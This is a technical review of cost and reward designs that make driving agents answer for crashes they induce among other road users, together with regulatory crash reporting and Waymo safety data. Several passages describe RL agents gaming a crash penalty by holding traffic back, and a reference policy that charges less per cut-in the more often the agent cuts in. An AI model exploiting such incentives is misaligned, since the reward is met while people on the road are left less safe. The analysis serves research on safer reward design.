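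A filter, also called a shield, tests each action for safety before the car carries it out and replaces any that fail. *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025) recommends a filter because agents trained with a cost budget may still enter dangerous situations. The filter in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) blocks a truck's lane change unless there is enough room to the vehicles ahead in both lanes and to the vehicle behind in the new lane. An RSS filter would do the same with *d*_min as the required gap, and would have blocked the cut-in ahead of B.

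*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) warns that a badly designed filter can make an agent too conservative, because the agent never experiences some situations. A filter that requires 103 m on both sides at highway speed would block almost every lane change in heavy traffic. These filters would prevent the phantom braking in the last example only if they also checked whether the braking was necessary.

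*Responsibility sensitive safety*, Mobileye's public explanation of the rules, describes the cut-in rule as helping an automated car notice when someone else crosses unsafely into its lane. An implementation that covers only this case protects the ego vehicle. To protect others, it also has to apply the rule when the ego vehicle changes lanes.

### An RSS-based reward in training

In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) built and tested the kind of RSS-based reward that their 2024 review had found missing. Their agent drove in the CARLA simulator, using a camera and a laser scanner to approach and cross intersections without traffic lights.

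The reward includes a risk penalty that rises smoothly from near zero to 1 as another vehicle or obstacle gets closer:

$$\text{penalty} = \frac{1}{\big(1 + (g_x/r_x)^{m} + (g_y/r_y)^{n}\big)^{q}}$$

Here *g_x* and *g_y* are the lengthwise and sideways distances between the centres of the two vehicles, minus the distances at which they would touch. The desired clearances are *r_x* and *r_y*, and the exponents *m*, *n* and *q* control the shape of the penalty. Abouelazm and colleagues calculated the penalty in two ways, first with fixed clearances of 2 m and 0.5 m, and then with clearances that depend on speed. The second version takes *r_x* from the RSS formula for a car ahead, but uses the time to collision instead for vehicles on crossing paths. The reward counts only the neighbour with the highest risk.

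The researchers compared this reward with one that was the same except for the risk penalty. They tested the agents at three intersections that were not used in training, with increasing amounts of traffic:

| Share of drives | Light traffic, without / with risk penalty | Medium traffic, without / with | Heavy traffic, without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 64.0% / 73.1% | 45.5% / 60.6% | 36.3% / 48.4% |
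| Collided | 35.5% / 19.6% | 53.9% / 30.5% | 62.7% / 38.8% |
| Left the road | 0.2% / 7.3% | 0.1% / 8.9% | 0.0% / 12.8% |

Abouelazm and colleagues report that their approach reduced collision rates by 21 percent on average. The table shows a drop of 21 percentage points, which is about 40 percent fewer collisions. But the agent also left the road more often, by an average of almost 10 percentage points, which offset nearly half of the improvement. The researchers describe this as a trade-off between keeping safe distances and completing the drive. The tests included no pedestrians, but on a real street, a car that leaves the road might drive onto a pavement.

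The results do not show whether the agent became safer for other people, because all the measures describe the agent's own drive and the collision rate excludes crashes between two other vehicles. The penalty was also not well suited to preventing such crashes. Its speed-dependent lengthwise clearances cover a car ahead, an oncoming car and a stationary obstacle, but the paper describes none for a car behind. The fixed clearance applies in both directions, but its penalty is only about 0.06 when a car directly behind is 2 m away, so it would be negligible for a cut-in 24 m ahead of B.

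Abouelazm and colleagues provide good evidence that RSS distances can help an agent avoid its own collisions at low speed. They leave open whether RSS prevents induced crashes. To find out, researchers would have to include the duty towards the car behind, count crashes among other road users, and test the agents in traffic where some drivers follow too closely.

### The careful driver in UN Regulation 157

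RSS judges drivers by whether they broke a duty, whereas UN Regulation 157, which covers the approval of automated lane-keeping systems, compares the automated car with a model of a careful and competent driver. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applies the regulation's standard to simulated crashes. It attributes a crash to the automated car if the model driver would have avoided it in the same situation.

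The regulation's model driver, called the fuzzy safety model, brakes gradually harder as the danger increases. It calculates two scores between 0 and 1. The proactive score *P* measures whether the car could stop if the one ahead braked hard, and the critical score *C* measures whether a collision is imminent at the present speeds and accelerations. The chosen braking is:

$$b = \begin{cases} 4P & \text{if } C = 0 \\ 4 + 2C & \text{if } C > 0 \end{cases} \quad \text{m/s}^2$$

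Comfortable braking is at most 4 m/s², and emergency braking reaches 6 m/s². The model driver takes 0.75 s to react and then increases the braking steadily.

Car B in the three-car example could have this driver. At B's and the ego vehicle's speeds, *P* starts to rise when the gap between them falls below about 110 m, and *C* when it falls below 20 m. At the moment of the cut-in, the gap is 24 m, *P* is 1 and *C* is 0, so the model gives a braking rate of 4 m/s². By the end of the driver's reaction time, the gap is 16.5 m, *C* is 0.84 and the braking rate is 5.7 m/s². B still avoids the ego vehicle, but the calculation leaves out car C, which may be unable to stop behind a driver braking that hard.

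Xiao and colleagues used the model to improve safety tests. They trained a simulated adversary to create collisions with an automated car, then replayed each collision with the adversary's movements unchanged and a reference driver controlling the automated car's speed. In urban scenes, the UN model would have avoided 88.7 percent of the 408 collisions, a Japanese model of a careful driver 79.7 percent, and a driver following RSS 97.1 percent. All three would have avoided 73.8 percent of the collisions, and 2.2 percent would have happened with any of them. The UN model would have avoided between 7.3 and 44.8 percent of the collisions generated by three other methods, so most of those collisions were poor evidence of a fault in the tested car.

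The choice of reference driver affects the verdict even when the replay is otherwise identical. The results also depend on the kind of road. At a German roundabout, the UN model would have avoided only 57.5 percent of the collisions. Xiao and colleagues note that a driver who can only brake has fewer ways to avoid a crash there, so some of the remaining collisions may have been avoidable by steering.

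Replaying a scene with a different driver is close to what a designer needs to identify induced crashes. But Xiao and colleagues apply the test only to collisions that involve the tested car, and all the road users are vehicles. The reference driver must also follow the tested car's original path and can change only the speed, so if the tested car cuts in, the reference driver does too. Even if the test counted the crash between B and C, it could not show what would have happened if the tested car had stayed in its lane.

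## Can a cost charge an agent for crashes it caused among others?

A cost based on responsibility-sensitive safety penalises a dangerous manoeuvre, but it does not count a resulting crash between two other cars. To count such crashes, the simulator has to monitor every vehicle, and the designer has to decide which crashes to charge to the agent.

### Penalising every crash in the scene

The simplest option is to charge the agent for all of them. Yan, Kreidieh and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Automatic Control of Vehicular Systems with Reinforcement Learning*, trained automated cars to reduce congestion in mixed traffic. For simulators that do not prevent collisions, they add a penalty to the reward:

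$$r_{\text{collision}} = -\lambda_{\text{col}}\, n_{\text{col}}$$

Here *n*_col is the number of collided vehicles anywhere in the scene, and λ_col is a fixed weight. When C hits B in the three-car example, *n*_col is 2, so the agent loses 2λ_col even though nothing touched the ego vehicle. The paper's experiments provide little evidence of how well this works, because their safety checks prevent most collisions.

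The penalty also covers crashes that the agent could not affect. Suppose 2 runs in every 100 contain a crash that would happen whoever drove the ego vehicle, and the agent's driving adds 1 more. In a batch of 100 runs, the number of unrelated crashes typically varies by about 1.4 through chance, which is more than the 1 crash that the agent adds. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, describe the same problem in teams that share one reward, where each agent gets a very noisy signal about its own actions, especially in a large team.

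A cost budget makes matters worse. If the budget allows 1 crash per 100 runs and 2 happen whatever the agent does, no policy can meet the budget. The multiplier λ then keeps rising until the agent gives almost no weight to its own progress.

The agent may also lower the count by holding traffic back. In one of Yan and colleagues' experiments, a tenth of the cars on a highway were automated, and they learned to slow the traffic behind them so that cars from a ramp could merge at a higher speed. This increased the total flow, which the reward measured. An agent with a crash penalty and no reward for flow could slow traffic in the same way to keep other cars away. If each of 20 passing cars has a 1 percent chance of crashing, letting only 10 through halves the expected number of crashes without making anyone drive better. Dividing the count by the distance that other cars travel would remove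 much of this incentive.

### Subtracting the crashes that would have happened anyway

Difference rewards, a method from the 1990s for teams of agents, remove the part of a shared result that an agent did not affect. Foerster and colleagues define the difference reward as the team's reward minus the reward it would have received if one agent had taken a default action instead. Applied to crashes, this gives a difference cost:

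$$D = K(\pi, \omega) - K(\pi_{\text{ref}}, \omega)$$

*K* is the number of crashes in a run, π is the agent's policy, and π_ref is a reference driver. The symbol ω stands for everything the two runs share, namely the starting scene and the other drivers' random choices. The second run is a matched run, like those of Yang and colleagues.

Suppose the agent's runs contain 3 crashes per 100 and the reference driver's contain 2. The difference is 1 crash per 100 runs, but it can arise in more than one way:

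| In 100 matched pairs of runs | The agent adds one crash | The agent causes two and prevents one |
|---|---|---|
| Crash in both runs | 2 | 1 |
| Crash only in the agent's run | 1 | 2 |
| Crash only in the reference run | 0 | 1 |
| Difference cost | 1 | 1 |
| Cost if negative differences count as zero | 1 | 2 |

The plain difference lets the agent offset a crash it causes with one it prevents. It also ranks policies in the same order as the scene-wide count, because the reference driver's expected total is the same for every policy. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) proves that subtracting a quantity the agent cannot affect leaves the average direction of learning unchanged. An agent could therefore still improve its score by holding traffic back. Taking the difference does remove unrelated crashes from the budget, but it reduces noise only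 if the crash counts in the two runs tend to rise and fall together.

Counting negative differences as zero, as in the last row, removes the credit for preventing crashes. Driving exactly like the reference then has a cost of zero, and blocking the road cannot lower it further. However, this version depends heavily on good matching. Suppose the agent is identical to the reference driver, each crashes in 2 of every 100 runs, and the other drivers' random choices do not match between paired runs. In almost 2 pairs out of 100, only the agent's run will contain a crash, so the cost will penalize the agent for crashes that happened by chance.

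### Which reference driver?

The earlier examples show how much depends on the comparison. The table shows whether the agent would be charged when C hits B under three possible references:

| What the ego vehicle did | No ego vehicle at all | A careful driver | A driver who makes the same cut-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in 24 m ahead of B | Charged | Charged | Not charged |
| Braked hard for a child | Charged | Not charged | Not charged |
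| Braked hard for an obstacle that did not exist | Charged | Charged | Charged |

Removing the ego vehicle is the worst choice of comparison because it penalises the emergency stop for the child. Comparing the agent with a careful driver gives the intended result in all three cases, including phantom braking, which responsibility-sensitive safety permits. This reference driver must be able to steer as well as brake, unlike the one in Xiao and colleagues' replays.

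The choice of reference driver also changes the size of the charge. An agent with 3 crashes per 100 runs is charged 2 against a reference driver with 1 crash and 1 against a driver with 2. It gets a credit of 1 against a reckless driver with 4. If the charge is the plain difference, changing the reference driver only shifts every policy's score by the same amount, but that shift can determine whether a policy meets its budget.

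*Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) acknowledges that choosing a default action can be problematic. Foerster and colleagues avoid the choice with COMA, a method that compares the value of each action with the average value of the agent's possible actions, weighted by how often the agent takes them. The difference can guide learning, but it cannot serve as a cost with a budget. It averages to zero over the agent's actions, so its expected total is zero however badly the agent drives.

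The designer must also choose when the reference driver takes over. In the three-car example, the crash comes 3.1 s after the cut-in. A reference driver who takes over 2 s before the crash starts with the gap already short and may be unable to prevent the collision. One who takes over at the start of a long drive may soon be in a different place from the agent, and later crashes in the two runs will be largely unrelated. Taking over 5 to 10 s before a crash seems a reasonable compromise.

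### How many runs does a rare crash need?

An 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 3 and 2 crashes per 100 runs, at the usual 5 percent significance level, requires about 3,800 separate runs per driver. With matched runs, about 780 pairs are enough if the agent causes one extra crash per 100 runs and prevents none, and about 2,350 if it causes two and prevents one. If crashes were a hundred times rarer, the test would require about 390,000 separate runs per driver, or 78,000 pairs in the best case.

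Training does not require each comparison to be conclusive, but the agent needs to experience enough induced crashes to learn from them. If negative differences count as zero, the simulator needs to replay only the runs in which a crash occurred. At 3 crashes per 100 runs, that means 3 replays instead of 100.

All this requires a simulator that can return to an earlier moment. On a real road, nobody can repeat the same moment with a different driver. Investigators can reconstruct a crash in simulation, but they have to assume how the other people would have reacted. Log replay does not work either, because the agent cannot cause others to crash in it.

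### Evidence from a simulated wildfire

The clearest recent test of this kind of comparison is in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*. Moghaddasi (2026) built a simulator in which eight agents fight a spreading fire. The simulator can restore any moment, including the state of its random number generator, and continue with a different action under the same random events.

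In one set of training runs, all agents shared the same reward. In another, each agent's reward was the amount of burning its own work prevented, measured by replaying one step without that work. The individual reward lowered the average burn score from 26.6 to 20.9 percent and did better in all eight pairs of runs that started from the same random seed.

A learned estimate would avoid the replays, but Moghaddasi found that agents trained with COMA-style estimates did no better than those trained with the shared reward. Four of the networks that produced these estimates predicted the team's overall result well, but the effects they assigned to individual actions were 9 to 42 times as large as those measured by replaying to the end of the episode. A network can thus predict the number of crashes in a scene and still badly misjudge the ego vehicle's part in them.

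The success with one-step replays may not carry over to driving. Water put on a burning cell has an immediate effect, whereas a cut-in may take several seconds to cause a crash. Replaying only the moment of impact would show no effect, because by then nothing the ego vehicle does can keep C from hitting B. Longer replays are noisier. Moghaddasi could not reliably rank one agent's 20 possible actions even with 256 replays per action, each continued to the end of the episode.

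### When either of two drivers would have caused the crash

The difference cost uses the simplest definition of causation, which is that the ego vehicle caused a crash if the crash would not have happened with the reference driver. This "but-for" test fails when a crash has two sufficient causes. Suppose the ego vehicle and another car, D, cut in ahead of B at the same moment from opposite sides. Either cut-in alone would make B brake hard enough for C to hit it. Replacing only one of the two drivers does not prevent the crash, so the difference cost charges neither.

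Moghaddasi's reward has the same property. If two agents treat the same cell the same way, both receive zero reward because removing either one would not change the result.

Formal definitions of actual causation deal with this by allowing a second change. The ego vehicle counts as a cause if, with D also driving carefully, the ego vehicle's cut-in would decide whether the crash happened. By this test, both drivers are causes. Charging each for a whole crash would count it twice, so a designer might instead use Shapley values, which average each driver's effect over every order in which the careful drivers could be replaced by the actual ones:

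| Order in which the actual drivers return | Crashes added by the ego vehicle | Crashes added by D |
|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle first, then D | 1 | 0 |
| D first, then ego vehicle | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The same calculation would attribute a quarter of a failed merge to each of the four egoistic highway cars in Toghi and colleagues' study, if the cars' roles were interchangeable. The calculation needs a run for every combination of drivers, so it takes 4 runs for two cars, 16 for four and more than a million for twenty.

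The but-for test may be good enough for a single agent in ordinary traffic. Two cars rarely cut in at once there, so the agent is still penalized for most of its bad cut-ins. The test's failure on simultaneous cut-ins matters more in self-play, where every car drives the same way and two may often cut in together.

The definition of harm can also decide a case. Suppose the ego vehicle's driving prevents a crash between B and C but causes one between two other cars, E and F. The number of crashes is unchanged, so the difference cost is zero. But if harming people means leaving them worse off than they would otherwise have been, the agent has harmed the people in E and F. To include this harm, the cost has to compare the runs separately for each road user:

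$$c_{\text{harm}} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \max\{0,\; k_j(\pi,\omega) - k_j(\pi_{\text{ref}},\omega)\}$$

Here *k_j* is 1 if road user *j* is in a crash and 0 otherwise. The cost in this example is 2, one each for E and F. The cost function has the same form as the courtesy term of Sun and colleagues, but covers everyone in the scene instead of one human driver.

### Dividing the duty to avoid a crash

Some methods divide responsibility before a crash instead of comparing outcomes afterwards. In *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023) start from a control barrier function, *h*, which is positive when a situation is safe. Two cars must together keep *h* from falling too fast as it approaches zero. In the paper's driving tests, *h* is 0.4 m less than the closest the cars would come in the next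 second if both kept their speed and direction.

For each car *i* in a pair, the rule can be written as:

$$e_i + \frac{m}{2} \ge \gamma_i, \qquad \gamma_1 + \gamma_2 \ge 0$$

*e_i* is the amount by which the car's own braking, acceleration or steering improves the rate of change of *h*. The margin *m* is what would remain if neither driver acted, and a negative margin means that at least one of them has to. Responsibility is equal when both values of γ are zero, and a positive γ gives that car a larger share.

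In the three-car example, just after the ego vehicle has entered B's lane, the gap is 24 m and closing at 10 m/s, so *h* is 24 − 10 − 0.4 = 13.6 m. If *h* may fall by half its value each second, as in the researchers' setting, the margin is 6.8 − 10 = −3.2. The ego vehicle's acceleration and B's braking must then add up to at least 3.2 m/s². Split equally, that is 1.6 m/s² each. If γ is 1 for B and −1 for the ego vehicle, B must brake at 2.6 m/s² and the ego vehicle needs to accelerate at only 0.6 m/s².

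Cosner and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate γ from recorded driving in Boston, on the assumption that the human drivers had done their share. The network generally gave more responsibility to the car behind. They then used the rule as a safety filter for a simulated car that they had deliberately made too eager to accelerate:

| | Assume the worst of others | Equal shares | Learned shares |
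|---|---|---|---|
| Human driving that broke the rule | 44.0% | 8.1% | 9.5% |
| Safety violations in simulation | 0.83% | 2.50% | 0.83% |
| Time off the road | 1.48% | 0.59% | 0.54% |
| Distance score | 290 | 309 | 308 |

Learned shares seem to combine the safety of the first method with the progress of the second. But there were only 120 simulated scenes, so the violation rates probably correspond to one scene for the first method, three for the second and one for learned shares.

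The network receives a map and the two cars' current positions and movements, but no record of how they got there. After a cut-in, it may therefore assign most of the duty to B, even though the ego vehicle created the short gap. One of the two crashes analyzed in the paper was similar. A car turned onto a road in front of another, which kept accelerating and hit it. Cosner and colleagues called the turn irresponsible but held the approaching driver ultimately culpable, though they acknowledged that their analysis was subjective.

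*Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions* (Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung, 2024) defines responsibility as a driver's willingness to depart from what it wanted to do. Each driver has a weight, the weights add up to 1, and the model finds the safe actions that minimise the weighted sum of squared departures. If the ego vehicle's weight is 0.25 and B's is 0.75, the ego vehicle makes three quarters of the adjustment, because its departures are penalised less.

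The researchers fitted these weights to data from pairs of people swapping lanes in a driving simulator. When a faster car came from behind, the model learned that the slower car gives way. By that rule, the ego vehicle in the three-car example should wait for B. When the cars started side by side at the same speed, people disagreed about who should go first, and the model gave both drivers equal responsibility in every situation. The researchers also had to specify by hand what each driver wanted to do.

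*Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (Remy, Chang and Leung, 2026) replaces the single answer with a range of possible allocations. The model uses the past 3 s of movement, so it could take a recent cut-in into account. It also applies the safety rule to every pair of cars at once. If C is too close for B to brake hard, the calculation can shift more of the adjustment to the ego vehicle, which no two-car method can do.

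There are no correct responsibility labels to test this model against, so the researchers checked how well it predicted cars' movements over the next second at one intersection. Its average error was 0.18 to 0.22 m, depending on the version, compared with 0.14 m for a similar model that predicted movements directly. This supports the view that the allocations roughly describe how people drive, but doesn't show how they should drive. A cost could penalise an agent for doing less than its share, but if tailgating or forcing gaps is common in the data, the model may learn to treat it as normal.

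### CARGO: responsibility for avoidable risk

Teng and colleagues come closer to a causal charge with another part of CARGO, their ramp-merging method, which trains several cars at once among simulated human drivers. They define an agent's causal responsibility as the risk to itself or others that it could have avoided by acting more safely. CARGO estimates this in four steps:

1. One network estimates which cars directly influence each other's next actions.
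2. Another generates eight possible futures for each action a car could take.
3. The predicted costs of the worst two futures are averaged to give the action's tail risk, written ρ.
4. The method compares the tail risk of the chosen action with the expected tail risk under a safer reference policy.

For car *k* at one moment, responsibility is:

$$\chi_k = \sum_j p_{kj}\,\big[\rho_{kj}(a_k) - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\,\rho_{kj}(a)\big]_+$$

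The weight *p_kj* is the estimated influence of car *k* on car *j*, and negative differences count as zero. Lowering the risk to one car therefore does not offset raising the risk to another.

CARGO's sum covers only the cars being trained. If B and C are human-driven, the danger to them does not add to the ego vehicle's responsibility. If they are trained cars, the crash between them can add to it, because B's own cost includes being hit by C. But the predictions cover only five steps, about a second at five decisions per second, and C hits B 3.1 s after the cut-in. CARGO would register the danger between the ego vehicle and B at the cut-in, but probably not the later crash.

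The reference policy has a weakness too. It is the agent's current policy with the riskier actions made less likely:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(a) \propto \pi(a)\,e^{-\rho(a)}$$

Suppose cutting in has a tail risk of 3 and waiting has a tail risk of 1. If the agent cuts in half the time, the reference policy does so 12 percent of the time, and the excess risk of a cut-in is 1.76. If the agent cuts in 99 percent of the time, the reference policy does so 93 percent of the time, and the excess risk falls to 0.14. The agent is therefore charged less for each cut-in as it cuts in more often. A fixed reference driver would avoid this.

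CARGO uses responsibility in addition to the ordinary cost. Each trained car has its own limit on the collision and time-to-collision cost mentioned earlier. If a proposed policy update would bring any car too close to its limit, the algorithm searches for a safer update and requires larger reductions in risk from the cars with more responsibility. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) also splits the cost of breaking a shared safety constraint unevenly among agents. Its tests include a task other than driving, in which robots carry a load past obstacles.

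Teng and colleagues tested each method in 300 episodes per traffic level. The table shows the share of episodes with any collision:

| Training method | Light traffic | Medium traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARGO | 2.0% | 2.7% | 4.7% |
| CARGO with equal responsibility | 7.0% | 5.3% | 6.7% |
| CARGO without responsibility or the correction step | 7.7% | 6.7% | 14.3% |
| Best other method at each level | 2.3% | 5.7% | 10.7% |

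Dividing responsibility by estimated cause worked better than dividing it equally. In heavy traffic, cars averaged 22.0 m/s instead of 13.9, though the difference in crashes was small enough to be chance. Equal division apparently slowed cars that were not creating the danger. In light traffic, CARGO and the best other method had similar numbers of crashes, about 6 and 7.

In heavy traffic, CARGO completed all the merges without a collision in only 31 percent of episodes. In most of the rest, nobody crashed but at least one car failed to merge. The crash rate includes collisions between human-driven cars, but the results do not list them separately. Those cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model, which makes chain collisions unlikely, so the experiment was a weak test of induced crashes.

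### The options compared

| Cost | Needs contact with the ego vehicle | Needs a fault rule | Needs a baseline | Covers induced crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego-only | Yes | No | No | No |
| At-fault | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Breach of responsibility-sensitive safety | No | Yes | No | Only the breach that leads to one |
| Every crash in the scene | No | No | No | Yes, along with unrelated crashes |
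| Difference cost | No | No | Yes, a matched run with a reference driver | Yes, unless another cause would have been enough |
| Learned shares | No | Yes, learned from human driving | In the later versions, what each driver wanted to do | Only the failure to do one's share |
| CARGO's responsibility measure | No | No | Yes, a safer version of the agent's policy | Only predicted risk to other trained cars |

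## What do regulators and road data count when an automated car contributes to a crash?

Nobody can replay a real crash with a different driver, so regulators depend on company reports, and researchers compare those reports with records of human driving. US reporting rules cover crashes that an automated car contributed to without touching anyone, but the robotaxi company Waymo's published safety comparison excludes these crashes.

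### What companies must report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, has required companies to report crashes involving automated cars since 2021. The current rules are in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect in June 2025 and runs until April 2028. The order defines a crash as a physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. An automated car is involved if it hits someone or something, or if it "contributes or is alleged to contribute" to another vehicle's impact, for example by how it steers, brakes or accelerates.

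In the three-car example, the ego vehicle would therefore be involved in the crash between B and C. The company would have to report the crash within five days if it killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or damaged a vehicle so that it needed a tow, or if any vehicle in the crash hit a vulnerable road user. These conditions apply to every person and vehicle in the crash, not only the automated car and its passengers.

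For less serious crashes, the deadline is the 15th of the following month. The company has to report them only if it expects the damage to exceed $1,000, or if the automated car hit another vehicle or object or was the only vehicle involved. The table applies these rules to cases in which nothing touches the automated car:

| What happens near the automated car | Must the company report it? |
|---|---|
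| C hits B after the cut-in, and an ambulance takes someone to hospital | Yes, within five days |
| C hits B, with $3,000 of damage and no other consequences | Yes, the following month |
| C hits B, with $800 of damage and no other consequences | No |
| An overtaking driver hits a pedestrian whom the stopped automated car was hiding | Yes, within five days, if the stopped car contributed or someone alleges that it did |
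| B brakes hard, and C stops in time | No, because there is no impact |
| A pedestrian jumps out of the automated car's way and breaks a wrist in the fall | No, because no vehicle hits the pedestrian |

These answers apply when the automation was on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash and the company knows about the crash. Under the order, information from any source counts as knowledge, including the car's own data, a news story or a lawsuit, and the company has to report an allegation even if it has not checked it. But if an automated car cuts in and drives away, two other drivers who crash as a result may blame only each other. If nobody connects the crash to the automated car, and the car's own data do not reveal it, the company does not have to report it.

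In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice from May, NHTSA keeps this definition of a crash and announces plans to make the order a permanent regulation. NHTSA says the reporting limits for minor crashes are meant to exclude cases where another driver hits a stationary automated car. As written, the limits also exclude minor crashes between two other vehicles. NHTSA acknowledges that a stationary automated car can contribute to a crash, and says companies must still report the serious ones.

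NHTSA also declined to require reports of near misses, because they would add to companies' workload. That concern is reasonable, since the agency already expects about 5,400 reports a year on automated cars. But near misses would probably be the best early evidence of induced crashes, because drivers like B must brake hard far more often than drivers like C fail to stop.

No one appears to have published a count of reported crashes in which nothing touched the automated car. Someone could compile one from the written accounts NHTSA publishes of each crash, though companies can ask the agency to withhold parts as confidential.

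### What Waymo counts

Waymo's *Safety Impact*, a regularly updated web page, compares the company's robotaxis with human drivers on surface streets in five US metropolitan areas. By June 2026, the cars had travelled 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. Waymo counts these crashes regardless of fault.

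However, it counts only crashes that involved contact with the Waymo car. Waymo explains that the human figures come from police records, which do not list vehicles that made no contact with anything. Including Waymo's own no-contact crashes would make its crash rate look too high compared with the human rate.

That is a good reason to leave them out of this comparison, but it means the comparison cannot show whether Waymo's cars induce more or fewer crashes than human drivers do. Adding the missing Waymo crashes would not fix this, because the police records contain no matching figure for human drivers. The surface-street benchmark also leaves out freeways, where a cut-in like the one in the three-car example would happen.

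Even among crashes with contact, the result depends on whose harm the measure includes. Waymo publishes one crash rate for airbags that deploy in its own car and another for airbags that deploy in any vehicle. Subtracting the first from the second gives the last row of this table:

| Crashes per million miles in which an airbag deployed | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the Waymo car, or in the human driver's own car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
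| In any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Only in someone else's vehicle | 0.24 | 0.55 | about −56% |

Waymo's cars did better on all three measures, but the improvement is largest when the measure covers only the car itself. This is probably because other drivers run into the back of Waymo's cars, and a frontal impact is more likely to set off airbags than one from behind. Front-to-rear crashes made up about 48 percent of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about 17 percent of those expected of human drivers. Waymo still had fewer of these crashes, 88 compared with the 169 expected of human drivers.

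### Who hits whom

Two other studies examined these rear-end crashes using the reports to NHTSA. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read companies' accounts of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024. They work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. They each judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, and discussed the case if no two of them agreed. They answered yes or maybe for 22 percent of the crashes.

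IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's cars were in 64 such crashes over about 50 million miles, a rate 68 percent lower than that of human drivers. The rate ranged from 76 percent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix to 4 percent higher in Austin, where there were few crashes.

Teoh and colleagues excluded incidents that they did not consider crashes, that happened off public roads, or that happened with the automation off. They list no exclusion for crashes without contact with the automated car, so their total could include an induced crash if a company reported it. They also judged whether the automated car was the primary contributor and found that it seldom was. A car that cuts in front of B can contribute to a crash without being the primary contributor, especially if C was tailgating.

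Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles rear-ended them 40 percent less often. The second figure is useful but indirect evidence about induced crashes. If Waymo's cars often braked for no reason or cut in too closely, we would expect the drivers behind to rear-end them more often than they rear-end human drivers. However, the figure leaves out crashes between vehicles further back.

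Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, reached a similar result without using mileage. In serious rear-end crashes from 2021 to 2024, driverless cars hit another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them, a ratio of 0.121. For human drivers the ratio is 1. The two Waymo rates give a similar ratio of 0.15 (0.09/0.60).

Jang warns that abrupt braking could lower this ratio by making other drivers hit the automated car more often. To check for this, Jang compared how often the cars were stationary at impact in rear-end crashes. The figure was 52 percent for automated cars and 65 percent for human-driven cars, and Jang saw no sign of a problem. This is a weak test because a car that brakes abruptly may still be moving when it is hit. The 40 percent fall in the rate of being hit from behind is better evidence.

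Jang's study also shows a problem with judging a car's role from these accounts, which the companies write. A language model was used to identify the striking vehicle from each account. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified it as such in only 7 of them. Jang therefore relied on the points of contact. People made Teoh and colleagues' judgements about the primary contributor, but they used the same kind of account, so those judgements may also favour the automated car.

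### Claims and case reviews

Insurance claims are another source of evidence. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on setting premiums for automated cars, summarises a study of liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. The study found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than for the overall driving population. Compared with recent cars that have modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent.

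A liability claim depends on who is responsible and doesn't require contact, so in principle B or C could claim against the company whose car cut in. But they would have to identify the car and show that it contributed to the crash. C's tailgating is much easier to prove, so claims data probably miss many induced crashes too.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* instead reviews, one by one, 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026. It concludes that Waymo probably could not have prevented most of them, but also discusses some to which the Waymo car's actions may have contributed. Of these methods, this one comes closest to showing what different driving would have changed, but it can cover only crashes that Waymo reported.

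### The Cruise crash

An October 2023 crash in San Francisco shows why a single verdict on fault can mislead. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors company. According to Koopman and Widen, the robotaxi braked hard but also hit the pedestrian. After it stopped, it lost track of the person and pulled over, dragging them underneath. Teoh and colleagues write that the dragging probably caused further injury.

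The human driver was responsible for the first impact. Koopman and Widen suggest that the robotaxi might have avoided the second by driving more defensively, though this is less clear. The dragging was avoidable because the car had already stopped and only had to stay still. Cruise tried to present the crash as a freak event that nobody could have foreseen. Koopman and Widen reply that a car should locate a person it has just hit before it moves again.

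A fault rule that gave one verdict for the whole crash could assign blame to the human driver and leave the dragging uncounted. A matched run that began when the robotaxi stopped would show that the robotaxi caused the dragging, whoever was to blame for the earlier impacts.

A collision cost that ends the simulated drive at first contact would also leave out the dragging, because the agent would never have to decide what to do next. This does not explain the crash, however. Koopman and Widen describe a car that lost track of a person and moved anyway, and they do not link its behaviour to a training cost.

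### Harm without a crash

Koopman and Widen argue that a car can avoid crashes and still endanger others, which is partly a criticism of the definitions in engineering standards. ISO 26262, a standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, defines harm as injury to people and addresses harm caused by malfunctions. A robotaxi that stops in its lane out of uncertainty may be working as designed, so the standard doesn't clearly cover the risk that it will delay a fire engine.

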